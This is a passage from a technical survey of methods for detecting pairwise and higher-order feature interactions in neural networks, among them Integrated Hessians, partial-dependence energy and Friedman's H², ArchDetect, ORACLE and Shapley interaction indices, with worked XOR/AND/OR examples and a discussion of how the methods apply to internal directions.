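Liu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, proposed a successor, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID). It divides every absolute weight by the largest one, then lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and adds each connection when the threshold reaches its weight. A group of features appears at a unit once all of them connect to the unit and the unit connects to the output, and it disappears when another feature joins it. The group's strength is the difference between the thresholds at which it appears and disappears.

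Suppose a unit has weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 from inputs A, B and C, and a weight of 0.7 to the output. The pair A and B appears at 0.7 and disappears at 0.3, so its strength at this unit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. NID would give the pair a strength of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, regardless of the weight from C.

On the same ten formulas and networks, PID had an average AUROC of 0.957 and NID 0.951. That gap is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.062 for PID and 0.070 for NID. Liu and colleagues also added each method's ten strongest interactions to five real datasets as new columns for a random forest. PID's columns did at least as well as NID's on all five, but they never raised the AUROC by more than 0.01 over the original columns.

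PID's clearest advantage is a stability guarantee. If a bit more training changes every normalised weight by at most δ, then any interaction found both before and after that training will change in strength by at most a constant times δ. PID builds its list of groups separately for each hidden unit, which suits the study of internal directions, although Liu and colleagues evaluated it only on outputs. Like NID, it uses absolute weights and ignores bias terms, so it can't distinguish ReLU(A + B) from ReLU(A + B − 1).

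### Layers whose weights give the exact interaction

ReLU makes interactions hard to read from weights because its effect depends on whether the unit is on. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this with bilinear layers, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs and applies no other nonlinearity. The score along any direction is then

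s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

where Q is a symmetric matrix that follows directly from the layer's weights and the direction. For two binary features, the interaction contrast is exactly 2Qᵢⱼ. A unit that computes (A − B)(A − B), for example, is an XOR. Its matrix has Q_AB = −1, which gives the contrast of −2. The score A² + B², which equals A + B for binary inputs, has Q_AB = 0, so it does not produce the false positive that NID does.

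Q can also be written as a weighted sum of squared projections of the input. In a model trained on handwritten digits, where the directions were the outputs for each digit, using only a handful of these projections per digit gave almost the same accuracy as the full model. Pearce and colleagues also applied the method to sparse autoencoder latents, which are internal directions, in a language model and found a small circuit that flips the sentiment of the next word after "not". The interacting inputs were latents of the layer below, not words.

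The main limitation is that the model must have bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that such models performed as well as ordinary ones when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. Stacking bilinear layers also produces products of more than two inputs, so a single matrix no longer describes the score.

### Second derivatives and Integrated Hessians

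The mixed second derivative ∂²s/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ measures how much the effect of a small change in one feature changes as the other varies. It is zero everywhere if the two features do not interact. In a bilinear layer it equals 2Qᵢⱼ at every input, but in most networks it varies, so its value at one input can mislead. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, and its output was nearly flat around each of the four possible inputs. The second derivative was close to zero at all four, although the features interact completely.

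Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues introduced, collects second derivatives along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which gives each single feature the attribution

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These attributions add up to s(x) − s(x′). Since φᵢ is itself a function of the input, one can apply Integrated Gradients to it again, to measure how much feature j contributes to the attribution of feature i. For two different features, this gives

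Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²s(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

For each feature i, summing Γᵢⱼ over all j, including j = i, gives the first-order attribution φᵢ, so the terms show how much each pairing contributes to it. The values below are for the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), using polynomials that match the running example's directions at all four inputs.

| Direction | Polynomial | φ_A | Γ_AA | Γ_AB + Γ_BA |
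|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AB | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| OR | A + B − AB | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Average | (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | A + B − 2AB | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Like marginal tests, first-order attributions can't distinguish AND, OR and the average, because all three give A a value of 0.5. The pair terms do distinguish them, and here they add up to half the interaction contrast. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ_AA as the main effect of A, but for AND it is 0.25 even though A alone leaves the score at zero.

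*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Integrated Hessians requires a function that is twice differentiable along the path. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks between pieces, where they do not exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off the kink and requires no retraining. A larger β keeps the network closer to the original but requires more steps to approximate the integral.

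With β = 10, the pair terms for the neuron ReLU(A + B − 1) total about 0.34. The polynomial AB gives 0.5, although the two functions agree at every input that can occur. The totals differ because the path passes through inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which are impossible for binary features. For ReLU(A + B), the total is about 0.08 and shrinks towards zero as β grows, so the method largely avoids NID's false positive.

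To explain an internal direction, a researcher can run the same calculation on s(x). Because Γ is linear in the function, the pair term for a direction is the sum of the neurons' pair terms weighted by w. Interactions with opposite signs cancel as they should, and after computing the terms for every neuron, a researcher can combine them for any direction in the layer. For a JumpReLU latent, it is simpler to explain the projection before the threshold, because the latent's score jumps at the threshold and has no derivative there.

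The choice of baseline affects which interactions can appear, because a feature at its baseline value has pair terms of zero. Suppose a direction is active when A is present and B is absent. If the baseline is absence, the inputs that activate the direction most strongly show no interaction between A and B. The interaction appears only on inputs that contain both, where the direction is inactive. Some features, such as a blood pressure reading, have no natural value for absence. For these, Janizek and colleagues average over many baselines drawn from the training data.

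### Experiments with Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues trained networks on sums of all ten pairwise interactions among five features. They then measured the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the interactions and the true ranking, where 1 means a perfect match. The scores were the networks' final outputs.

| Method | Products, whole dataset | Products, single inputs | Max and min, whole dataset | Max and min, single inputs |
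|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Second derivative at the input | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| NID | 0.86 | n/a | 0.88 | n/a |

Plain second derivatives did as well as Integrated Hessians over the whole dataset. The path integral in Integrated Hessians made a difference on single inputs, but it still ranked maxima and minima poorly. The maximum of two features also contains main effects, so the right answer for a single input is unclear.

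In a second test, the target was a sum of 20 interactions among ten features. Janizek and colleagues took the interactions that each method ranked highest, replaced them with noise, and retrained the network. The error rose faster with Integrated Hessians' rankings than with those from NID or the plain second derivative, and about as fast as with those from a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, a method from game theory. But they estimated that with 500 features, the sampled version would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs, while Integrated Hessians remained practical.

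Janizek and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. It rated "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network rated the sentence as negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In sentences with several negative adjectives, the adjectives interacted positively with each other. They attribute this to saturation, since a prediction already close to its limit can't become much more negative. An internal direction that only counted negative words would show no such interaction, so a result for the output may not hold for the directions that feed into it.

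Pair terms can't show whether three features act jointly or only in pairs. With a baseline of zero and all features at 1, each pair term is 1/9 for x₁x₂x₃ and 1/4 for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) apply Integrated Gradients a third time, which gives a three-way term of 1/27 for the triple product and zero for the sum of pairs. This resolves the case that NID gets wrong. They recovered the pairs and triples in a simulated function of eight variables from 500 observations, using a smooth statistical model instead of a neural network. The number of terms grows with the cube of the number of features.

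### Similarity between two embeddings

Text-embedding models turn a text a into a vector e(a), and search systems compare two texts a and b by the dot product e(a) · e(b) or the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For a fixed b, the dot product is an activation score for a along the direction e(b). A first-order attribution can show that the word "coffee" in a raised the similarity, but not which word in b it matched. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) therefore divides the score among pairs of words, one from each text.

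They start from the familiar interaction contrast, with a reference input r, such as a string of padding tokens, in place of an absent text:

f(a,b) − f(r,b) − f(a,r) + f(r,r)

If the model maps the reference to the zero vector, the last three terms are zero and the contrast equals the whole similarity. Neither text then contributes anything on its own, just as neither feature of an AND does. The contrast also equals an integral of mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to each text. Because the two texts interact only in the final product, this integral splits into two integrals of first derivatives, called integrated Jacobians. The method therefore works for ReLU networks without smoothing. Summing over the numbers that represent each word gives a table with one value for each pair of words.

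Existing models don't map a padding string to zero, so Möller and colleagues shifted the embeddings and fine-tuned the model. The best adjusted model's rank correlation with human similarity ratings was 85.9%, versus 87.6% for the best standard model. Attributing the score to activations at shallower layers took more integration steps. For the adjusted model, 50 steps gave an error of about 0.005 at layer 9, but layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and errors for shallower layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. Attributions to deep layers are easier to compute, but the activation at each position there already includes information from other words.

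*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to unmodified models, including ones that compare captions with images. The pair values then add up to the contrast, which approximates the similarity only if the references have similarities close to zero. The method still takes a lot of computation. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reports that it needs two backward passes through the model for each embedding dimension, or 1,536 for an embedding of 768 numbers.

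For explaining an internal direction, the larger limitation is that the table has no entries for pairs of words within the same text. In one example, the model matched "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. The table gives separate values for "not" with "bad" and "good" with "bad", splitting the joint effect of "not" and "good" between them. Integrated Hessians is the better choice for a fixed direction because that joint effect is the interaction we want to measure.

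### What attention layers change

Language models combine words through attention layers. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the other positions, and it computes the weights from the input itself. This affects the methods differently:

| Method | Requirements | With attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| NID and PID | A dense first layer, with a fixed weight from each raw feature to each unit | No fixed weights connect words at different positions |
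| Bilinear weights | A bilinear layer that produces the direction | Gives interactions among the layer's inputs, which attention has already mixed |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives and a baseline | Works, because attention is smooth |
| Integrated Jacobians | Two separate encoders, first derivatives and a reference for each input | Works if no attention runs between the two inputs |

One could apply NID to the dense layers in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, but the inputs to those layers are activations that may already depend on many words. A high score would therefore indicate an interaction between activations rather than between raw features.

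Integrated Hessians can be applied to attention models, but the baseline becomes harder to interpret. Words are discrete, so Janizek and colleagues moved each word's embedding gradually from zero to its actual value and summed the results over the embedding's dimensions. The intermediate embeddings don't correspond to any word. A word with a zero embedding still occupies a position and can receive attention, so this baseline differs from a sentence without the word.

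## Changing two inputs at once and measuring the activation

A researcher can set two raw features to chosen values, run the model, and record the activation score. This is simpler than Integrated Hessians, which requires derivatives along a path of inputs that may not resemble any real sentence or table row. Setting the values directly works for any architecture, even for latents whose scores jump at a threshold, and it can produce as many examples of a rare combination as the researcher wants. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on final outputs.

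### The two-way table

To study features A and B, the researcher takes a sample of real inputs, sets A and B to one pair of values in all of them, and leaves the other features unchanged. The average score over the sample is called the partial dependence at that pair. Repeating this for every pair of values fills a table F(a,b), with a row for each value of A and a column for each value of B. For a continuous feature such as blood pressure, a dozen values spread over its range are usually enough.

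To isolate the interaction, Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, remove what each feature does separately:

r(a,b) = F(a,b) − mean of row a − mean of column b + overall mean

They call the average of the squared residuals r(a,b)² the energy of the interaction. It is zero exactly when the table is additive. For AND, the residual when both features are present is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. The other three are 0.25 or −0.25, so the energy is 0.0625. With two balanced binary features, every residual is plus or minus a quarter of the interaction contrast, so the energy is the squared contrast divided by 16. This gives 0.25 for XOR, 0.0625 for AND and OR, and 0 for the average.

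AND and OR have the same energy because squaring discards the sign. The residual at (1,1) distinguishes them, since it is +0.25 for AND and −0.25 for OR. Residuals are best read beside the original table. The AND direction is active in only one cell, but all four residuals have the same magnitude because that cell also raises the means of its row and column.

A table can show where an interaction occurs as well as how strong it is. In a model of French motor insurance claims, Gao and Sun found that the strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, came mostly from new cars of one brand. The model predicted 2.3 times as many claims for these cars as the separate effects of age and brand would imply. The raw data show the same pattern, with 0.45 claims per policy-year for these cars, 0.08 for older cars of the same brand, and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

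This method has two advantages for internal directions. First, each sampled input contributes to every cell, so anything the other features add separately cancels out, whereas in recorded data it adds noise to the comparison. Second, one run of the model gives the activations of the whole layer, and the residual table for a direction w is the sum of the neurons' residual tables weighted by w. Testing all 2,016 pairs of 64 binary columns on 1,000 sampled inputs takes about 8 million runs, but those runs cover every direction in the model. Gao and Sun made 1.7 billion predictions in about four minutes for 1,225 pairs of continuous features, but they used small models, and a large language model would be far slower.

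### Friedman's H-squared and its ranking problem

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu, 2008) introduced a family of interaction statistics based on partial dependence. The best known, H², is the energy divided by the total variance of the table, which gives the share of the pair's joint effect that no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce. For balanced features, H² is 1 for XOR and one third for AND and OR.

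Some studies report H instead of its square. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) found values of H between 0.04 and 0.18 for six pairs of inputs to a network that predicts how snow reflects sunlight. It concluded that the inputs act mostly additively. The square of the largest value, 0.18, is about 0.03, so the interaction accounts for about 3% of the variance in that pair's table.

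A share depends on the main effects as well as the interaction. The running example shows how much this matters when the features are rare. In the last two columns below, A and B are each assumed to occur in 5% of inputs, and each cell is weighted by how common its values are, as in Gao and Sun.

| Direction | Energy, features at 50% | H², features at 50% | Energy, features at 5% | H², features at 5% |
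|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.10 |
| AND | 0.0625 | 0.33 | 0.0023 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.0625 | 0.33 | 0.0023 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR has four times the energy of AND in both cases, but when features are rare, H² is much higher for AND than for XOR, because a rare feature has a large main effect on an XOR and almost none on an AND. The weights also make every energy much smaller. A researcher can give all four cells equal weight to compare what directions compute regardless of word frequencies.

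Gao and Sun derive the general condition. Let E be a pair's energy and M the variance due to its main effects, so that H² = E/(M + E). If one pair has more energy than another, H² still ranks it lower whenever its ratio M/E is higher. In their example, four independent variables each take the values −1 and +1, and the score is

10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄

where ε is a tiny error left over from training. The real interaction, between x₁ and x₂, has an energy of 1 and main effects of 100, so its H² is 1/101. The spurious one has an energy of ε² and no main effects, so its H² is 1 no matter how small ε is.

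They compared H² with the energy on twelve formulas with known interactions, using boosted decision trees. Recall@15, the share of the true pairs that a method ranks in its top 15, was 0.48 with H² and 0.88 with the energy on the same fitted models and grids. Of the false pairs in the top 15 for H², 88% joined two features that had no effect on the target. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true interactions had the ten largest energies, but H² ranked only five of them in its top 15. The other ten pairs in that top 15 had energies at least four orders of magnitude smaller.

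On neural networks trained on the same formulas, the energy scored 0.95 using only the networks' predictions, about the same as Integrated Hessians (0.94) and well above Neural Interaction Detection (0.67).

A second study, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026), found the same weakness in H² when comparing interaction measures on seven simulated functions. H² ranked the true pairs first on the functions themselves and on random forests, but its precision fell to 0.54 on boosted trees and 0.15 on neural networks. Three other measures, averaged over inputs, made no such errors on the models they applied to.

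For an internal direction, it therefore makes sense to rank pairs by energy. Energies are in squared units of the score, so they can't be compared directly between a neuron with large activations and one with small activations. Dividing every energy by the variance of the direction's score makes them comparable without changing the order of the pairs. H² is still useful once a pair is known to matter, because it shows how much of the pair's effect a label such as "A or B, separately" would miss. Neither measure has a built-in cutoff. Gao and Sun set theirs by checking whether a second, separately trained model reproduces each table.

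### ArchDetect

Averaging over inputs can hide an interaction the same way single-feature tests do. In three-way parity, for example, the contrast for A and B changes sign when C is added, so if C is balanced, the averaged table for A and B is flat and its energy is zero. One remedy is to calculate the contrast for each input separately and square it before averaging, so opposite signs can't cancel.

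ArchDetect tests each pair of features with only two settings of the other features. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu proposed it in *How does this interaction affect me?* to explain a single input x by comparing it with a baseline x′, such as a sentence with an underscore in place of each word. The method calculates the interaction contrast for a pair twice, changing the two features between their values in x and in x′. The other features keep their values from x the first time and from x′ the second time. The pair's score is the average of the two squared contrasts.

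A pair's contrast can differ between the two settings. Suppose a direction is active only when A, B and C are all present, and the input contains all three. With C at its baseline, A and B have no effect, so their contrast is 0. With C present, the contrast is 1, so the pair's score is 0.5. For three-way parity, the contrasts are −2 and 2, and the score is 4.

For p features, the search takes p² + p + 2 runs of the model, because most runs are used for many pairs. A 30-word sentence takes 932 runs. Each run also gives the score of every latent at every position, so the same runs can be used to explain all the latents.

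In one benchmark, the input had 40 features, each equal to 1, and the baseline set them all to −1. ArchDetect had an AUROC of 1.0 on all four test functions. Two-way ANOVA, Neural Interaction Detection and two indices based on Shapley values scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on the three functions that contained ANDs, which is close to guessing. Tsang and colleagues designed the functions around ArchDetect's two settings, which gave it an advantage. Most of the ANDs had 20 conditions, and a random combination of values meets all 20 about once in a million times, so a method that samples random combinations will almost never include one that does. On Gao and Sun's twelve formulas, which had more general kinds of interactions, the framework that includes ArchDetect had a Recall@15 of 0.77.

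ArchDetect can miss interactions that require some features to be present and others absent. Tsang and colleagues assume that no interaction among more than three features depends on such a mixture. This is reasonable when an absent feature is replaced by a meaningless underscore, but less so for a table in which the absence of a diagnosis is informative. For example, a direction might be active when A and B are present and C and D are absent. On an input that contains all four, ArchDetect finds the pair A–B with the other features at the baseline, and the pair C–D with the others at their input values. It finds no link between the two pairs. A and C, for instance, interact only when B is present and D is absent, but ArchDetect tests them only with B and D both absent or both present.

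Tsang and colleagues tested whether more settings would change the results by adding them one at a time for BERT, a language model trained here to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and ResNet152, an image classifier. The first two settings gave quite different lists of top pairs. From the third onwards, each new setting changed the list much less. These results are for the models' class scores. Internal directions could behave differently, since some latents may be active only in contexts that neither the input nor the baseline provides.

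Researchers already measure latents on altered text, though not with this contrast. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserts tokens into text and classifies latents by how they respond. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the latents studied received more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. Such latents may still depend on more than one word. For example, a latent that is active on "bank" only after "river" would have all its activation on one token but depend on two. Inserting each word separately and then both together would show whether a latent depends on the combination.

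### Screening features by their contrast with all the others

With many features, even p² runs may be too many, so a researcher needs a shortlist that keeps pure interactions. Oh's method, localized case-based feature importance, provides one. It takes a randomly chosen background input z and measures the interaction between A and all the other features together:

d = s(x) − s(x with A from z) − s(z with A from x) + s(z)

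If A acts additively, d is zero for every x and z. Averaging the absolute value of d over many background inputs measures how far A departs from additivity, so positive and negative values don't cancel. For XOR with balanced features, d is −2 or +2 for one background input in four and zero for the rest. The average is therefore 0.5, even though A has no marginal association with the score.

Oh tested this on tree-based models of data with five interacting pairs hidden among 10 to 200 features. At every size, the twelve highest-scoring features included all ten interacting ones. With up to 50 features, testing only the pairs among those twelve found as many true pairs as testing every pair. At 50 features, it took 4 seconds per input instead of 41. The number of runs in the first stage grows in proportion to the number of features, as in marginal tests.

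A contrast at a single input can't identify the logic behind it, however. Oh gives two cases with balanced binary features, using averages over background inputs in place of a fixed baseline:

- The direction computes OR, and both features are present. The contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.
- The direction computes AND, and only A is present. The contrast is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

In the first case, either feature is enough by itself. In the second, A has no effect without B. When Oh tried to distinguish the two cases on fitted models using only the sign and size of such values, the accuracy was zero. Adding the effect of the remaining features on their own raised it to about 75%. With only two features, looking at all four cells of the table is easier.

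### ORACLE

Filling a separate table for every pair requires many runs of the model. In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimate all the tables at once with a regression. They divide each feature into a few bins, then fit the model's predictions with a constant, an effect for each bin of each feature, and an effect for each combination of bins in each pair of features. They centre the interaction tables so that every row and column adds up to zero, then rank the pairs by the root mean square of their table's entries, which is the square root of the energy with equal weights.

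The method is limited to small tables because the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of features. With five bins, eight features require 481 coefficients and 64 features require about 32,500. Using more, narrower bins also leaves too few inputs in each cell. On a dataset of aerofoil noise measurements, the quality of the ranking fell from 0.98 with five bins to 0.85 with nine. The joint regression did not always help. On the same data, averaging predictions separately for each pair scored 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the full method.

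Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods based on Shapley values. NDCG@5, used below, measures how well a method's top pairs match the true ranking, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Inputs to the explained network | ORACLE | Best Shapley-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Five binary factors, simulated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five physical measurements (aerofoil noise) | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Eight numerical columns (the kin8nm dataset) | 0.99 | 0.94 |
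| Eight components of ResNet-18's image activations | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Eight components of BERT's text activations | 0.81 | 0.96 |

ORACLE's advantage on tables is limited evidence in its favor, because the confidence intervals on both real tables overlap. The "true" ranking also comes from functional ANOVA, which ORACLE approximates directly, while Shapley methods measure something else. Its losses on the image and text data are more informative because they occurred under its own definition of interaction strength. Kim and colleagues attribute these losses to the inputs. Each component mixes many properties of an image or text, and small changes within one bin can alter the prediction in ways that a single value per bin can't represent.

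In those two tests, ORACLE explained the output of a small network that took the activations as inputs. The tests therefore show that binning is a poor way to describe interactions between components of an activation space. They do not test the opposite task of explaining an internal direction in terms of raw table columns. ORACLE's results on ordinary tables give some reason to expect it to work for that task if few columns matter.

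### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to altering inputs is that the altered versions may be impossible. *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualising interactions, illustrates this with bicycle rental data, where changing only one column can produce a winter day in July. For the same reason, *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) describes H² as unreliable when features are highly correlated. Taking the other features from real inputs keeps them consistent with each other, but not with the two the researcher changed.

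Suppose that A and B always occur together, so the only real inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). AND, OR and the average give identical scores on both. The two-way table can separate the three directions only by the cells (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. The network assigns scores to those inputs, but no training example directly influenced those scores. Gao and Sun point out that models trained by the same algorithm on different data tend to extrapolate into empty cells in the same way, so even agreement between two models doesn't show that the pattern reflects the data.

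Some impossible inputs are easy to avoid. If one column is a severity index calculated from several vital signs, the researcher can recalculate it after changing any of them. It also helps to count the real inputs in each cell before interpreting the table. FINCH avoids the problem by averaging over subsets of real rows instead of creating new ones. It can use recorded activation scores, so it needs no further runs of the model, but it can't provide examples of a combination missing from the data.

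### Marginal and conditional sampling

When a method replaces a feature's value, marginal sampling draws the new value from the whole dataset, regardless of the input's other features. Conditional sampling draws it from inputs that resemble the one being explained, which keeps the combination of feature values plausible.

Oh compared the two on random forests for six real datasets, with 20 explained inputs from each. For conditional sampling, he drew replacements from the 20, 50 or 200 rows most similar to the input, judged by the two features most correlated with the one being replaced. The comparison concerns how each method ranked single features by their effect on the output:

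| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ), all datasets | 0.47 to 0.82 |
| Rank correlation, California house prices | 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Rank correlation, medical insurance charges | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Overlap between the top three features | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| Change in the share of the effect due to interactions | at most 0.07 |

The rankings differed most for strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude. The overall share of interaction hardly changed, so the choice affects which features a researcher would name more than whether interactions appear important.

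Oh reports that marginal sampling detected interactions better than conditional sampling, which uses plausible replacement values, in a simulation where one member of the interacting pair had a correlation of 0.8 with a third feature. Conditional sampling picked out the true pair with a precision of 0.79 for random forests and 0.84 for boosted trees. One likely reason is that similar rows have similar values of the feature being replaced, so the replacement changes little and leaves a weaker signal.

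According to Oh, the differences arise because the two methods measure different things. Marginal sampling shows how the model responds when a feature changes, while conditional sampling describes effects within the distribution of the data. To see the distinction in the hospital example from earlier, suppose a direction depends only on a "shock" column, and shock occurs exactly when a patient has both fever and low blood pressure. Let fever and low blood pressure be independent and each affect half the patients.

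Changing fever and blood pressure while leaving the shock column alone does not change the score, because the direction uses neither column. The marginal table is therefore constant, and its energy of zero is correct. The conditional table contains the average score of real patients in each of the four groups. It is the AND table, with an energy of 0.0625, which is also correct because the direction is active on exactly the patients who have both signs.

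The label "fever with low blood pressure" accurately describes which inputs activate the direction, but it is wrong as a description of what the network computes or as a basis for predicting what happens after editing a column. Oh uses marginal sampling by default and recommends reporting both marginal and conditional results when features are strongly correlated. With two binary features, the conditional table consists of the four recorded averages, so reporting it requires no extra runs. If the two tables differ, it makes sense to check whether a correlated column outside the pair explains the difference.

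## Dividing one activation among groups of inputs

Methods from game theory divide the activation score of a single input x among its features, which they treat as players in a cooperative game. For each subset S of the n features, the value v(S) is the model's score when the features in S keep their values in x and all the others are set to a baseline. If N is the set of all features and ∅ the empty set, then v(N) is the score of x and v(∅) is the score of the baseline. The methods divide the difference, v(N) − v(∅), among single features or groups of them.

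An activation score can serve as v, but nearly all the studies in this section used a model's final output.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, adds the features one at a time in a random order and credits each with the change in score when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list four properties that no other way of crediting single features has together:

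- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: features that play identical roles get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: the values for a sum of two games are the sums of their values.

Because of linearity, one set of runs covers every direction in a layer, as it does for the two-way tables in the previous section.

For the XOR direction at the input (1,1), with an all-zero baseline, adding A first raises the score from 0 to 1, so A gets +1. Adding B then returns the score to 0, so B gets −1. In the other order the credits swap, so each feature's average is exactly 0. This result follows from efficiency and symmetry alone. The credits must sum to 0 because the input and the baseline both score 0, and they must be equal because the two features play identical roles. Judging by these averages, neither feature would seem to matter,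 although removing either one activates the direction.

Marginal tests and Shapley values both miss XOR, but in different cases, because a marginal test averages over inputs and a Shapley value averages over the orders in which features are added. At the input (1,0), A gets a Shapley value of 1, and at (0,1), B does. Someone who explained only the inputs that activate the direction would therefore mistake XOR for OR, since either feature would seem to be enough.

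The attributions depend on the baseline. If we average over balanced data for the absent features instead of setting them to zero, v(∅), v({A}) and v({B}) are all 0.5, and each feature gets −0.25 at (1,1). The interaction then looks like two separate negative contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation.

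### Three ways to credit a pair

To credit a pair, one can use the interaction contrast with some set T of other features present:

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {A,B}) − v(T ∪ {A}) − v(T ∪ {B}) + v(T)

With only two features, T is empty and there is one contrast. With more features, the contrast can change with T. The main indices differ in how they weight the contrasts for different T and in what part of the activation they assign to single features.

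The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized in 1999, gives every size of T the same total weight. Its distinguishing recursive property is that the index for A and B equals A's Shapley value when B is always present minus A's Shapley value when B is always absent. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so including the pairs makes the total wrong. For XOR at (1,1), the index gives 0 for each feature and −2 for the pair, although v(N) − v(∅) is 0.

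The Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency. One first chooses an order k, the largest group that will receive credit. At order two, a single feature gets only the change it makes to the baseline, v({A}) − v(∅). A pair gets the average contrast over random orderings, where T contains the features that come before both members of the pair. For XOR this gives:

- A: 1 − 0 = 1
- B: 1 − 0 = 1
- A and B together: 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

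The three numbers add up to zero, as they should, and correctly show that each feature activates the direction alone but that the features cancel when they occur together. When a score requires a whole group of features, this index, unlike others, gives credit to smaller groups only if they have the maximum size k.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They look for single and pair terms whose sum best predicts v(S) over all subsets S, with an exact match for the empty and the full set. With the weighting that yields ordinary Shapley values when there are no pair terms, the solution is unique, and it has all four of Shapley's properties in their extended form. With two features, the terms can match all four scores exactly, so Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor agree:

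| Direction at (1,1) | Shapley value of A and of B | Order-two term for A and for B | Order-two term for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Shapley values, like marginal tests, can't distinguish AND, OR and the average. The order-two terms can.

With three features, the indices give different values. The next table gives the order-two values for three directions when A, B and C are all present. Each cell shows the value of a single feature, then the value of a pair.

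| Index | All three present (AND) | At least two present | Odd number present (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 1, −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |

For the parity of three features, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both assign 1/3 to each feature and zero to each pair. They assign the same values to a plain average of the three features, so an order-two explanation can fail to show a three-way interaction, just as the Shapley value fails to show XOR. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for assigning zero to every pair in a majority vote, and Faith-Shap does the same when there are three features.

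Shapley-Taylor gives a nonzero pair term in all three columns, but it gives the same values for "all three" and "at least two". Faith-Shap gives each feature of the three-way AND a value of −1/6, although none of them ever lowers the score. Its predictions are more accurate, though, with a squared error over the eight subsets of 1/6, compared with 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

Tsai and colleagues show a worse case for Shapley-Taylor, with 11 features. The score is zero when fewer than two features are present. Otherwise, each feature present adds 1 and each pair of them subtracts 0.2. With all 11 present, the score is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. The score is also zero with any one feature alone, so every Shapley-Taylor value is zero. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each feature and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula.

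Shapley-Taylor fails here because it depends heavily on behavior near the baseline. For a pair, the total weight on contexts of size t is proportional to n − 1 − t, so the smallest contexts get the most weight. In Faith-Shap, the weight is proportional to (t + 1)(n − 1 − t), which is largest for medium-sized contexts.

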